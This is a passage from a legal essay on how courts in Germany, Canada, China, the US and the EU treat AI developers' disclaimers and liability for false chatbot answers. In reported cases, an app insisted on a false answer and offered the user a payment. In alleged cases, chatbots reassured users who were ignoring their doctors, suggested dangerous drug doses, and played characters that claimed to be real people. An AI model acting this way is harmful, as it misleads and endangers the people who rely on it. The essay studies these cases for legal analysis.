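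Courts also haven't decided what happens when a company ignores a complaint. Starbuck and Keene both argue that, once notified, Google knew about particular falsehoods and not just that its models make errors. If this argument succeeds, a disclaimer will offer little protection after a victim complains, and developers will need staff who read complaints and can act on them. If it fails because the responsible engineer never saw the complaint, companies will have a reason to stop their legal departments from passing complaints to engineers.

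Section 230 could still make much of this case law on disclaimers irrelevant. Neither OpenAI's request for summary judgment nor Google's Delaware motion relied on the statute, which suggests that the companies' lawyers doubt it covers text their own models generate. A future defendant might invoke it anyway, and a court that accepted the defense would dismiss the claim without considering what the disclaimer said or who had read it.

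## How courts outside the United States have treated disclaimers

Google's lawyers made an argument very close to a disclaimer when the regional court in Munich heard the two publishers' case against the company. They said that people know not to trust AI-generated information blindly and can check it using the links in an AI Overview. The court still ruled against Google on 28 May 2026.

### An accusation that no source had made

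The judgment, LG München I (2026) (LG is short for *Landgericht*, a regional court), concerns two related publishers, one of which runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. In January 2026 someone searched for the shop's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices, trapped customers in subscriptions and kept changing its name. It advised readers not to pay. A search six days later produced a different text with similar accusations. Both texts cited a law firm's article that was about another company and did not mention the publishers.

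Google argued that it was only running a search engine. Under the case law of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a search engine that lists other people's pages has to act only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich judges declined to extend that rule to AI Overviews because they regarded the one in this case as Google's own statement.

An ordinary results page shows links and short extracts, but the overview confirmed the suspicion in the search terms, sorted the accusations under headings and added advice. No linked page had that structure and, more importantly, none connected the publishers with the dubious company. The court attributed this new statement to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

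The court also thought that Google could do something about such errors. A search engine can't easily check whether a stranger's website is accurate, but it can compare its own overview with the pages it draws on. The publishers had nobody else to sue, because the linked websites had never accused them of anything. If Google were not responsible, nobody would be liable for errors that only Google could prevent.

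Google also had to prove that the most damaging factual claims were true. It offered critical customer reviews, but the judges found reviews by unknown users too weak and noted that neither Google nor its AI appeared to have checked them. Putting this burden of proof on a developer gives it a reason to build a model that can support its accusations. Google won on two minor points. It did not have to withdraw a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector, because the claim was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof and the publishers had not disproved it. The court also refused to ban a sentence that it could not find in either overview.

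### Readers who could have checked

The court held that even if users can compare an AI Overview with its links and know that they should, the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this principle to newspapers. Many people read only the front page, so courts judge a headline that makes a complete statement on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The court reasoned that an AI Overview also makes a complete statement by itself.

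The court added that Google had praised the overview as useful, but that much of this usefulness would disappear if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and check every link. Any developer that relies on a blanket disclaimer has the same problem, because the more seriously users take the warning, the less time the product saves them.

In the German case, Google's overview carried a label identifying it as AI, and three dots beside it opened a box of information about the source. The judges found no hint in the overview that its content might be unreliable, so readers normally had no reason to check it. The court did not have to consider what effect a prominent warning next to the accusation would have had, so its ruling does not settle whether disclaimers can protect Google in Germany.

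Under the court's reasoning, a blanket disclaimer would still have little effect, because the court was already prepared to assume readers knew that AI can make mistakes. A warning that this particular answer might have confused two companies would be different, because it would change how someone reading quickly understood the answer. After the publishers complained, Google's search did produce some overviews that warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. Those overviews were not part of the dispute, but they show that the system could distinguish the two.

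### An order that does not depend on fault

The publishers sought an injunction rather than damages. German law grants one against anyone who causes an unlawful interference, even if they were not careless. The Munich publishers therefore did not have to show what the defendant should have done differently, whereas Walters lost in Georgia partly because he could not show this about OpenAI. Evidence that a developer worked hard on accuracy, or took care by warning users, is no defense to a claim for an injunction like this one.

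Losing costs a developer fairly little, though. The court barred Google from repeating eight claims about one publisher and seven about the other, and ordered it to pay most of the legal costs. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order. German courts impose such fines only if the company was at fault, and they generally require fault for damages over a false statement too. A developer's precautions, and perhaps its warnings, could therefore matter again if a court later considers fines or damages.

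In the running example of 1,000 damaging falsehoods a year, suppose each injunction costs the developer $20,000 in legal fees and staff time. If 20 victims sue, halving the falsehoods saves $200,000. The fix costs $10 million and brings in $6 million of business, so the developer would need to save $4 million in injunction costs to break even, which would require 400 of the 1,000 victims to go to court. Like notice-and-blocking, injunctions mainly give developers a reason to correct errors that someone reports.

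Injunctions at least make it risky to wait for an error to go away. Google pointed out that its search no longer showed the disputed texts, but the court replied that Google had signed no binding promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat them and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again. Unlike a newspaper, which knows what it will print, a developer whose model composes every answer afresh can make that promise safely only if it has a filter that works or has corrected the underlying error.

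The judges said that a developer's duty to check might arise only after it receives a complaint, but the publishers had complained twice. Google had replied that it could not process complaints sent to the first email address and had referred the publishers to an online form. Three weeks after the first complaint, it asked for more information. If later courts do require a complaint, German law will resemble the notice-and-blocking duty that Volokh proposes. The Munich court's version would be somewhat broader, however, because the court refused to limit checking to obvious violations.

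### A second order and Google's appeal

The regional court in Aachen has since followed the Munich court in an order of 24 September 2026 about AI Mode, a part of Google Search that answers questions with its own text (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). The claimant was a doctor who had been a professor and head physician at a university hospital until June. AI Mode attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits that all concerned a different professor. The criminal case was about sexual coercion, according to Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*.

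The doctor wrote to Google on the day he found out. Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter did not change that. The court granted the injunction less than four weeks after he found out, without hearing from Google first.

The Aachen judges thought checking would have been easy. They wrote that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, it would have found that the statements were false. This is close to the recheck Volokh proposes, and is similarly unreliable if the model accepts every objection. But Google had two letters explaining the mistake, and running the check would have taken very little effort.

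Google said in June that it would appeal the Munich ruling (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). Neither Pfitzer nor Löffel Abrar, both writing in October, mentions a decision on the appeal, and there appears to have been none by December 2026. The appeal would go to Munich's higher regional court, whose decisions in interim injunction proceedings are final. The Federal Court of Justice could hear the dispute only if it became a full lawsuit.

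### Grok's claim to be based on facts

The Munich judges noted that there was no warning. An earlier Hamburg ruling had relied on a chatbot's own assurance that it was reliable, which is worse for a developer than a missing warning. The case concerned a list that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted on X in August 2025 of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. One of them denied receiving any such money, directly or indirectly, and xAI offered no evidence that the organisation had received any.

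On 23 September 2025, LG Hamburg (2025) rejected the idea that people discount a statement merely because an AI wrote it. Grok described its answers as based on facts, so the judges expected users to give them particular weight. They held that xAI had adopted the statement at issue by presenting it on Grok's account.

The order is three pages long and doesn't discuss a disclaimer, so it leaves open how much legal protection one would give. It does suggest that advertising reliability while disclaiming it, a combination Wachter and colleagues criticised, carries a legal risk. If a court treats the advertised reliability as a reason people believe the answer, a developer may have to choose between advertising its model as reliable and using a disclaimer to avoid liability. But the court valued the dispute at only €10,000, which is hardly enough to make xAI change how it markets Grok.

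### Two applications that failed

Google also won in Germany in September 2025, when the regional court in Frankfurt refused a group of doctors an injunction over an AI Overview about penis enlargement. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the overview wrongly stated that surgeons sever a hidden part of the penis and move it outwards. The doctors relied on competition law, which restricts how a dominant company may obstruct other businesses, and complained that fewer people were clicking through to their websites.

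The German court thought that a false AI Overview could be an unlawful obstruction, especially on a health question, but it did not consider this mistake serious enough. It found that the context corrected the error for an average user. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* quotes the court's conclusion that the overview was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. The judges did not decide whether the text was Google's own statement.

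This decision favors informative answers more than disclaimers. The surrounding text about the operation helped Google, which gave readers information that a general warning could not. The reasoning fits awkwardly with the Munich judges' concern for people who read only the beginning, because a patient who stopped after the false sentence would have been misinformed.

heise online also reports that Google labels its AI texts "experimental" and has restricted them on sensitive subjects such as medicine and finance, in some cases to less than one percent. If that is right, the company has reduced its exposure partly by answering less often. That protects people from false answers without making the remaining ones any more accurate.

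The second failed application is harder to reconcile with the Munich ruling. LG Berlin II (2026) dismissed a perfume company's claim over Google's AI texts on 1 June 2026, four days after that ruling. When users asked for "scent twins" of well-known perfumes, Google's AI named cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. The company argued that Google was using its trademarks and had done nothing to distance itself from the texts.

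The Berlin judges found that Google did not need to distance itself from the content of an AI Overview. They reasoned that a reasonably attentive user recognises the overview as a new way of presenting search results and does not expect Google to write content of its own. They thought the links and preview images made this clear, but would have reached the same view even if the AI had not expressly referred to its source. They also found that Google does not steer the content, which depends on what other people have published. The Munich court, by contrast, had treated Google's influence over its algorithms as a reason to hold it responsible.

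SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) identifies the same core question in both cases, which is when a platform has to treat an AI feature's output as its own statement. The different areas of law explain some of the disagreement. A trademark claim requires the company to use the mark in its own commercial communication, not just create the technical conditions for others to use it. The facts also differ, because the imitation perfumes existed and their sellers did compare them with the famous brands, whereas no website had accused the Munich publishers.

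Even so, if other courts applied the Berlin reasoning to false accusations, Google would avoid responsibility because users understood the format, even if it displayed no warning. That would weaken the incentive to be accurate more than a disclaimer does, since a disclaimer at least warns users to be careful. For now, the Berlin ruling is about trademarks, and the perfume company had expressly said that its case did not concern Google's failure to act on a complaint.

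### Businesses that answer through a chatbot

Search companies usually develop the AI they display, whereas many other businesses deploy AI developed by others. On 12 May 2026, the higher regional court in Hamm decided a case against Aesthetify, a German provider of cosmetic treatments, over its chatbot. Vetrugno reports that the court based the company's duty on unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. An appeal could produce that court's first ruling on who is legally responsible for AI-generated text.

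Unfair competition law can cover some falsehoods that defamation law does not. Consumer associations and competitors can ask a German court to stop misleading commercial statements without waiting for a customer who has lost money and is willing to sue. The law does not cover a chatbot's answer about history or somebody's neighbour unless a business uses the answer to promote something.

Rulings in Munich, Hamburg and Aachen support the principle that a company is responsible for what its AI tells the public. Vetrugno sees the German rulings as converging on this principle, but the Frankfurt judges left open whether an AI's statements are attributable to the company, and the Berlin judges came close to the opposite view.

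A Canadian case shows that a deployer can lose even when its chatbot links to the correct information. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that a traveller could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew at full price and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

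In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, and pointed to a page on its website with the correct information. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of the site more than another, or why they should check one against the other. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

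The tribunal's decision mentions no general accuracy warning, so Air Canada could rely only on the link. A clear notice that only the policy page was binding might have made Moffatt's trust in the chatbot look less reasonable. The decision resolved a small claim and binds no other court. The conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot probably worked quite differently from today's models.

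The tribunal's treatment of checking still makes economic sense. Air Canada could correct the answer once for everyone, while a warning leaves each customer to check it every time. Following the link would have taken Moffatt about a minute, but the checks add up across customers. If 10,000 customers a year ask the same question and each check costs $1, the checks cost $10,000 a year, while a correction might cost $500.

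Deployer liability can also put indirect pressure on developers. A business that must compensate customers for false answers has a good reason to pay more for a reliable model, or to switch models if its current one fabricates too often. The pressure on developers depends on whether the business can measure differences in reliability between models.

### Warnings as part of a developer's care in Hangzhou

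Outside the United States, the clearest example of a court counting warnings in a provider's favour comes from China. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang was using an AI app to research university applications, and it gave him false information about a university's campus. When he objected, the app replied that it was right. It then offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and told him he could sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes. The app acknowledged the mistake only after Liang supplied the university's official information. He sued the provider in that court for 9,999 yuan.

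The court dismissed his claim in a judgment that became public in January 2026. It held first that the promise was not binding, because an AI is not a legal person and the provider had never agreed to let the model make binding declarations on its behalf. In Canada, Moffatt won his claim because the airline's chatbot described the airline's own fares, and a customer had good reason to think it spoke for the company.

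The judges then applied ordinary fault liability rather than the strict liability that Chinese law imposes for defective products. They treated the app as a service and observed that there was no workable quality standard for testing all of its possible outputs. They reasoned that false information from such a service is not normally dangerous in itself, and that a provider has limited ability to predict or control individual answers. They also worried that strict liability would burden the industry and slow innovation.

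This made the provider's precautions decisive. The court expected it to do three things:

- keep illegal and harmful content out of the answers, where the law is strictest;
- tell users prominently about the limits of the technology;
- use the measures common in the industry to make answers more reliable.

The provider had placed warnings on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It had also used retrieval, in which the model consults outside documents before it answers. The court concluded that the provider had taken reasonable care.

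The warnings here satisfied only one of the three duties, and a provider that had displayed the same notices but done nothing about accuracy would have failed another. The standard is modest, though, because courts expect a measure only once it has become common.

The judges indicated, however, that a provider may have to give a clear warning when it gives an answer that could affect someone's important interests, and not just in its general notices. That would push providers towards specific warnings for questions about health or money. The court did not treat Liang's question as one of those cases, although choosing a university is an important decision.

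Liang also failed to show any damage. He had noticed the mistake, and there was no evidence that the false answer had changed an application or caused him any loss. So he would have lost even if the app had displayed no warnings, much as Walters would have in Georgia. Neither side appealed, so no higher court has considered whether the reasoning holds when a claimant relied on a false answer and was harmed by it.

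### A disclaimer and the duty to keep data accurate

noyb's complaint on Holmen's behalf avoids most of these questions about readers, because the data protection duty it relies on protects the person described. A warning to somebody else does nothing to make that person's data accurate.

noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output, adjust its model and pay a fine. OpenAI has some room to reply, because the law asks for reasonable steps and judges accuracy in light of what the data are for. It could say that a model produces likely text rather than a record about anyone. That reply becomes less convincing as the company adds web search and encourages people to ask factual questions.

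A task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has already sided with noyb on the narrow question of disclaimers. It wrote in its 2024 report on ChatGPT that warning users about unreliable output is helpful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle. The task force's views were preliminary, and it did not decide any complaint. No decision on Holmen's case appears to be public as of December 2026.

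A ruling in his favour could matter more to developers than an injunction for one claimant. Authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the basic principles of data protection, and can order changes to how it processes data. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $800 million, far more than the fix in the running example costs. However, regulators rarely impose fines close to the maximum. The rules also protect only individuals, so the Munich publishers could not use them.

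### The decisions compared

The table leaves out damages and fines that a claimant could still seek in separate proceedings.

| Court or authority | Warning shown | Weight given to it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich I, May 2026 (Google AI Overview) | AI label, with more information behind a menu | None; the judges found no hint of unreliability | Injunction; Google announced an appeal |
| Aachen, September 2026 (Google AI Mode) | None reported | None reported | Injunction, without a hearing for Google |
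| Hamburg, September 2025 (Grok) | None mentioned in the order | None; Grok's claim to be factual counted against xAI | Injunction |
| Frankfurt, September 2025 (Google AI Overview) | "Experimental" label on Google's AI texts | None reported; the context corrected the error | Injunction refused |
| Berlin II, June 2026 (Google's AI search texts) | No express distancing; links to sources | The judges considered a warning unnecessary | Trademark and competition claims dismissed |
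| Hamm, May 2026 (Aesthetify's chatbot) | None reported | None reported | Duty based on unfair competition law; appeal allowed |
| Hangzhou Internet Court, January 2026 (AI app) | Welcome page, user agreement and chat interface | Counted as part of reasonable care | Claim dismissed; no damage shown |
| British Columbia tribunal, February 2024 (Air Canada's chatbot) | No general warning recorded; link to the correct policy | The link did not excuse the airline | C$812.02 for the customer |
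| Norwegian data protection authority (ChatGPT) | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." | Not yet decided, as far as is known | No published decision |

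## Whether a warning is enough under product and consumer law

Under US product liability law, a warning may not be enough if the maker could have removed the danger. Many state courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under section 2, a product has a defective design if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Under comment l, an official note to that section, a maker that can reasonably design out a risk must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place, because people may never see the warning or may ignore it.

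The previous Restatement, from 1965, let a seller assume that people would read and heed a warning, so a product that was safe for anyone who followed its label was not defective. The Texas Supreme Court relied on the newer rule, in comment l, in Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez (1998). A mechanic had tried to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, and the tyre exploded. Its label warned against this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The court still held the manufacturer liable because a safer design for the edge of the tyre was available.

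Unlike that label, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" specifies neither the exact mistake nor its consequence, so it should excuse a developer even less. But under comment l, an adequate warning is normally enough when no safer design is reasonably available, and developers will probably argue that this is true of fabrication.

### What a safer design would be for a model that fabricates

The requirement to show that a safer design was available at the time of sale is by far the most controversial part of the 1998 text, according to the commentary *Restatement Third, Torts*. For a language model, the safer design could be a version that searches the web before answering, rechecks risky claims, or declines some questions. A court would have to count the loss of useful answers as a disadvantage of that design.

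Suppose a model gives ten million answers about health in a year, 1,000 of them lead to injuries costing $50,000 each, and users value each answer at $8. The table shows each measure on its own.

| Measure | Harm prevented | Cost, including lost answers | Worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning that leads users to check 5% of answers, at $1 each | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | Yes, but $47.5 million of harm remains |
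| Recheck that halves the harmful answers | $25 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Declining the riskiest 10% of questions, which account for 70% of the injuries | $35 million | $8 million | Yes |
| Declining every question about health | $50 million | $80 million | No |

On these figures, a developer that only displayed the warning would lose under comment l, because the recheck and the selective refusals were both reasonable. It could still answer most health questions. The rule therefore gives legal force to the conditional position on disclaimers.

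Real claimants have to find such figures themselves. Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, used ChatGPT for advice about dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. *Winters v. OpenAI* (Tech Justice Law, 2026), the complaint his lawyers filed in San Francisco in July, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to rest in a recliner and told him his condition was not yet serious. On 13 July 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. According to the complaint, his doctors thought immobility was the likely cause.

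His lawyers argue that OpenAI should have built in hard stops for conversations about medical care, and that it already had the technology, since it ended conversations over copyright requests. That is some evidence that a medical stop was feasible, but it doesn't establish that one was reasonable. Recognising a request for song lyrics is probably easier than recognising when a tender groin is an emergency, and a stop on all medical conversations would resemble the last row of the table.

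A narrower design, in which the model asks about missing symptoms, may be easier to defend. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) describes an Oxford study in which chatbots correctly diagnosed 94% of cases when researchers supplied the full clinical details. Members of the public using chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time, largely because they left out symptoms and the chatbots didn't ask about them. Asking could prevent some injuries without the model refusing to answer.

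Winters may also point to GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI announced in May 2026 with a 71% reduction in factual problems in health answers, according to ArentFox Schiff. But he used GPT-4o, released two years earlier, so he would have to show that a comparable improvement was possible at the time. Federal courts don't admit a later improvement as proof that the earlier design was defective, partly to avoid discouraging companies from improving their products. California courts do admit it in strict liability cases, because they think a mass producer is unlikely to leave a danger in place just to avoid creating that evidence.

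California differs from the Restatement in two other ways that affect disclaimers. First, once a claimant shows that a design caused the injury, the maker, which has the relevant figures, must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Second, a claimant can instead argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A blanket disclaimer could help the developer against that argument, because someone who reads every day that ChatGPT makes mistakes can't expect it to make none.

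It is unclear whether that notice would prepare anyone for advice to stay at home with a dangerous condition. Winters's complaint doesn't fully pursue this question. Its paragraph on consumer expectations is about chatbots that encourage delusions, which is not what he says happened to him.

Comment l also addresses only some of the harm from false answers, because product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage, not lost reputation or purely financial loss. The rule could push developers to improve answers about drug doses or electrical wiring, but it would do little for Mark Walters or Wolf River Electric.

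### Books, flight charts and chatbots

This applies only if a chatbot, or at least the part that went wrong, is a product. Courts have long declined to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected their claims against the publisher, holding that strict liability was designed for physical objects and that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether a book is accurate.

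The readers also argued that Putnam should have warned them that the book was incomplete or that nobody had checked it. The judges refused to require either warning. They reasoned that a publisher couldn't know what to warn about without investigating the contents, and that a general notice was unnecessary because publishers don't guarantee accuracy. A developer treated the same way would have little need for a disclaimer. But Putnam neither wrote nor edited the book, whereas a developer builds the system that composes the answer.

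Ten years earlier, in Aetna v. Jeppesen, the same court had treated a flight chart as a defective product after an airliner crashed near Las Vegas. The chart's numbers were correct, but its two diagrams used very different scales, which could mislead a pilot who relied on the diagrams. In the mushroom case, the judges explained that such a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while a book about using a compass is pure thought and expression. They added that software might also count as a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

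A chatbot can serve as either a guidebook or a chart. Someone who asks it how to recognise edible mushrooms gets something like a page from a guidebook, but someone who uploads a photograph of a mushroom and asks whether to eat it is using the chatbot as an instrument. Winters uploaded X-rays and laboratory results and received a recovery plan written for him, which is closer to the chart. His lawyers will still have to explain why the words in that plan were more than ideas.

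The leading US ruling on chatbots as products is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerns Character.AI, an app on which users talk to AI characters. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to *Game of Thrones* characters on the app, died by suicide in February 2024. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it.

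The alleged defects included the absence of age checks and characters that imitated human habits, such as stuttering. Conway drew on a Florida ruling that treated Lyft's app as a product in a case where the app allegedly distracted a driver. She reasoned that although Setzer may have been harmed through conversations, the alleged design defects made those conversations possible.

Her distinction between design and expression is hard to apply to fabrication. A false sentence about a drug is an expression, but training a model to guess, or releasing it without access to medical sources, is a design choice. A claimant would presumably sue over the training, and the developer would reply that only the sentence caused harm. AEI took the developer's side in *Free speech or culpable conduct*, which found "a mountain of case-law precedent" for dismissing such claims on free speech grounds. In a later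 critique, AEI argued that Garcia's case was about a chatbot's words, however her lawyers framed it. Conway was not prepared to decide so early in the case whether those words were protected speech.

Character.AI displayed the notice "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" This is an unusually strong warning because it disclaims every statement instead of stating that some may be wrong. Conway did not discuss it when she ruled on whether the app was a product or on the claim that the company failed to warn of its dangers. She also let a deceptive trade practices claim proceed, based partly on allegations that many characters insisted they were real people. A company would struggle to rely on a notice if its own chatbot contradicted it in this way.

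One point in Conway's ruling on the failure-to-warn claim favours developers, though. Under Florida law, claimants who didn't read a product's warning, or who already knew the risk, can't show that a better warning would have protected them. Garcia had not yet had to prove a history of heeding warnings, but a later claimant could lose because they didn't read the notice on the screen. Design claims matter more for accuracy because they don't depend on whether anyone read a warning.

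Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the case in January 2026, leaving its legal questions unanswered. The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed in principle to settle several other families' claims. A law firm's article on Mondaq, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, describes the product question as still open and notes that courts have not adopted any general theory of when a chatbot is defective.

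Claimants can avoid the product-or-service question by suing for negligence. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, even though the court would not extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The Hangzhou court classed AI answers as a service but still asked whether the provider had taken reasonable care. Negligence has no formal rule like comment l, but a jury can decide that a careful company would have done more than warn.

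### The warning's role in suits over medical advice

As of December 2026, no court appears to have relied on a disclaimer to decide a claim over false medical, drug, legal or safety advice from a chatbot. The known cases are at an early stage, so disclaimers have so far featured only in claimants' allegations.

Winters's lawyers call OpenAI's notice about mistakes a "small, meager label" and argue that a careful company would have prominently disclosed how inaccurate its medical advice could be and told people not to use it in place of a doctor's. Their account of the conversations is more damaging. In October 2024, when Winters asked about numbness in his thigh, ChatGPT told him to consult a healthcare provider. By the following February, it was interpreting his test results and offering a treatment plan without that advice. The complaint alleges that such disclaimers became rarer as the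 conversations grew longer.

If the allegation is right, the specific warning disappeared as Winters came to rely more on the model, leaving only the blanket one. The October answer also suggests that it was technically feasible for a model to give the better warning. OpenAI maintains that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

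Three other suits involve medicines:

- The family of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, alleges that ChatGPT suggested increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations of drugs. Their claims include defective design and failure to warn, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports.
- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.
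- David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).

The allegations by Winters and Rosenthal weaken the usual defence of a blanket disclaimer. The notice tells users to check important information, and the obvious person to check medical advice with is a doctor. If a model's output reassures a user who is ignoring a doctor, it discourages the precaution the notice recommends.

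Cases involving false legal information have gone differently, because a lawyer usually submits the chatbot's output to the court. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. The fine gave lawyers a reason to check their citations, but OpenAI paid none of it.

A ruling on the disclaimer in the medical cases may take a while. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes those twelve as mainly about psychological harm. Winters's case has since joined the group. The judge may first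 have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI could settle before anyone rules on the disclaimer.

### Software under the EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. A model already on sale by that date may therefore fall outside the new rules until its developer replaces or substantially changes it.

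The directive makes a company liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. No contract can exclude or limit that liability towards the injured person, so a $100 cap in the terms of use would have no effect on such a claim. Under the directive's preamble, much as under comment l, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A clear warning could still reduce the compensation, because courts may take the victim's own fault into account.

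The directive lets people claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. It doesn't cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss. Arve Hjalmar Holmen could not use the directive just because ChatGPT falsely called him a murderer, though he might have a claim if the falsehood had made him ill.

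Europe has a similar rule to the one in the mushroom guide case, even for physical injuries. The preamble states that information is not a product and gives the content of e-books as an example. In its 2021 Krone judgment, decided under the 1985 directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was separate from the printed paper.

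That reasoning could help a claimant suing a chatbot's developer, because a chatbot's purpose is to produce answers, whereas the horseradish tip had nothing to do with how well the newspaper functioned as a physical object. A developer would argue that the answers are still information. Until a court decides, developers face a real but uncertain risk of strict liability for dangerous advice, and no disclaimer can remove it.

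### Terms that limit what the developer owes

Other laws regulate terms of use directly. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the contract to their detriment. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair begins with those that limit a company's liability for a customer's death or injury. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 forbids businesses to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

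A 2019 EU directive on digital content deals more directly with accuracy. It requires digital services to perform as well as consumers can reasonably expect, taking the company's public statements into account. It also protects people who provide personal data instead of paying. A company can offer less only if it tells the consumer about the specific shortfall and the consumer expressly and separately accepts it. An accuracy disclaimer in terms of service that everyone accepts with one click probably doesn't meet those conditions.

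However, consumers can't reasonably expect a chatbot that never errs. The directive's remedies are a correction, a price reduction or cancellation, and a $20 subscription will seldom be worth a complaint. Consumer groups in Europe can bring collective claims, which would matter more to a developer with millions of subscribers.

US law leaves more room for such terms, mainly where the loss is financial. Under section 18 of the Restatement, a seller's disclaimers and a buyer's waivers don't defeat a valid product liability claim for personal injury. Massachusetts doesn't let sellers of consumer goods and services disclaim the basic implied warranties of quality, though no court seems to have applied that statute to a chatbot. California voids terms that exempt a company from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury, and its Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that this includes caps on damages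 for wilful injury. Fabrications are rarely wilful, so a court might well enforce OpenAI's $100 cap against a Californian user who claims that careless advice lost them money.

Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute doesn't restrict disclaimers.

A liability cap can hinder a claim before any court has examined the cap. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a parent described suing Character.AI over harm to a son, Lincoln. The company argued that a contract he had supposedly accepted at 15 required arbitration and capped its liability at $100. The parent said Character.AI had threatened years of appeals if the family did not agree to arbitrate. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, as Garcia did on her son's behalf, but a family must be able to afford the legal fees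 to dispute the matter.

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September, would remove much of this uncertainty. It would define AI systems as products and let claimants sue over either an unreasonable design or inadequate warnings, so a good warning would not by itself defeat a design claim. Developers could not enforce terms that waive a user's rights, dictate where or how the user must sue, or "unreasonably" limit liability, though that last restriction leaves room for some caps.

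The bill's definition of harm is much broader than the EU's, because it includes "financial or reputational injury". Anyone harmed could sue, including a third party who never used the model. Someone in Walters's position could argue that a reasonable alternative design would have rechecked the accusation. But the bill would also allow strict liability for defective products, and the Supreme Court requires fault in defamation cases. A court would probably have to read a fault requirement into the statute or refuse to apply strict liability to reputational injury.

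The bill makes an exception for risks that are open and obvious to an ordinary user, but only for claims about warnings. Developers could argue that the exception covers them because, after years of notices, everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. However, the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18.

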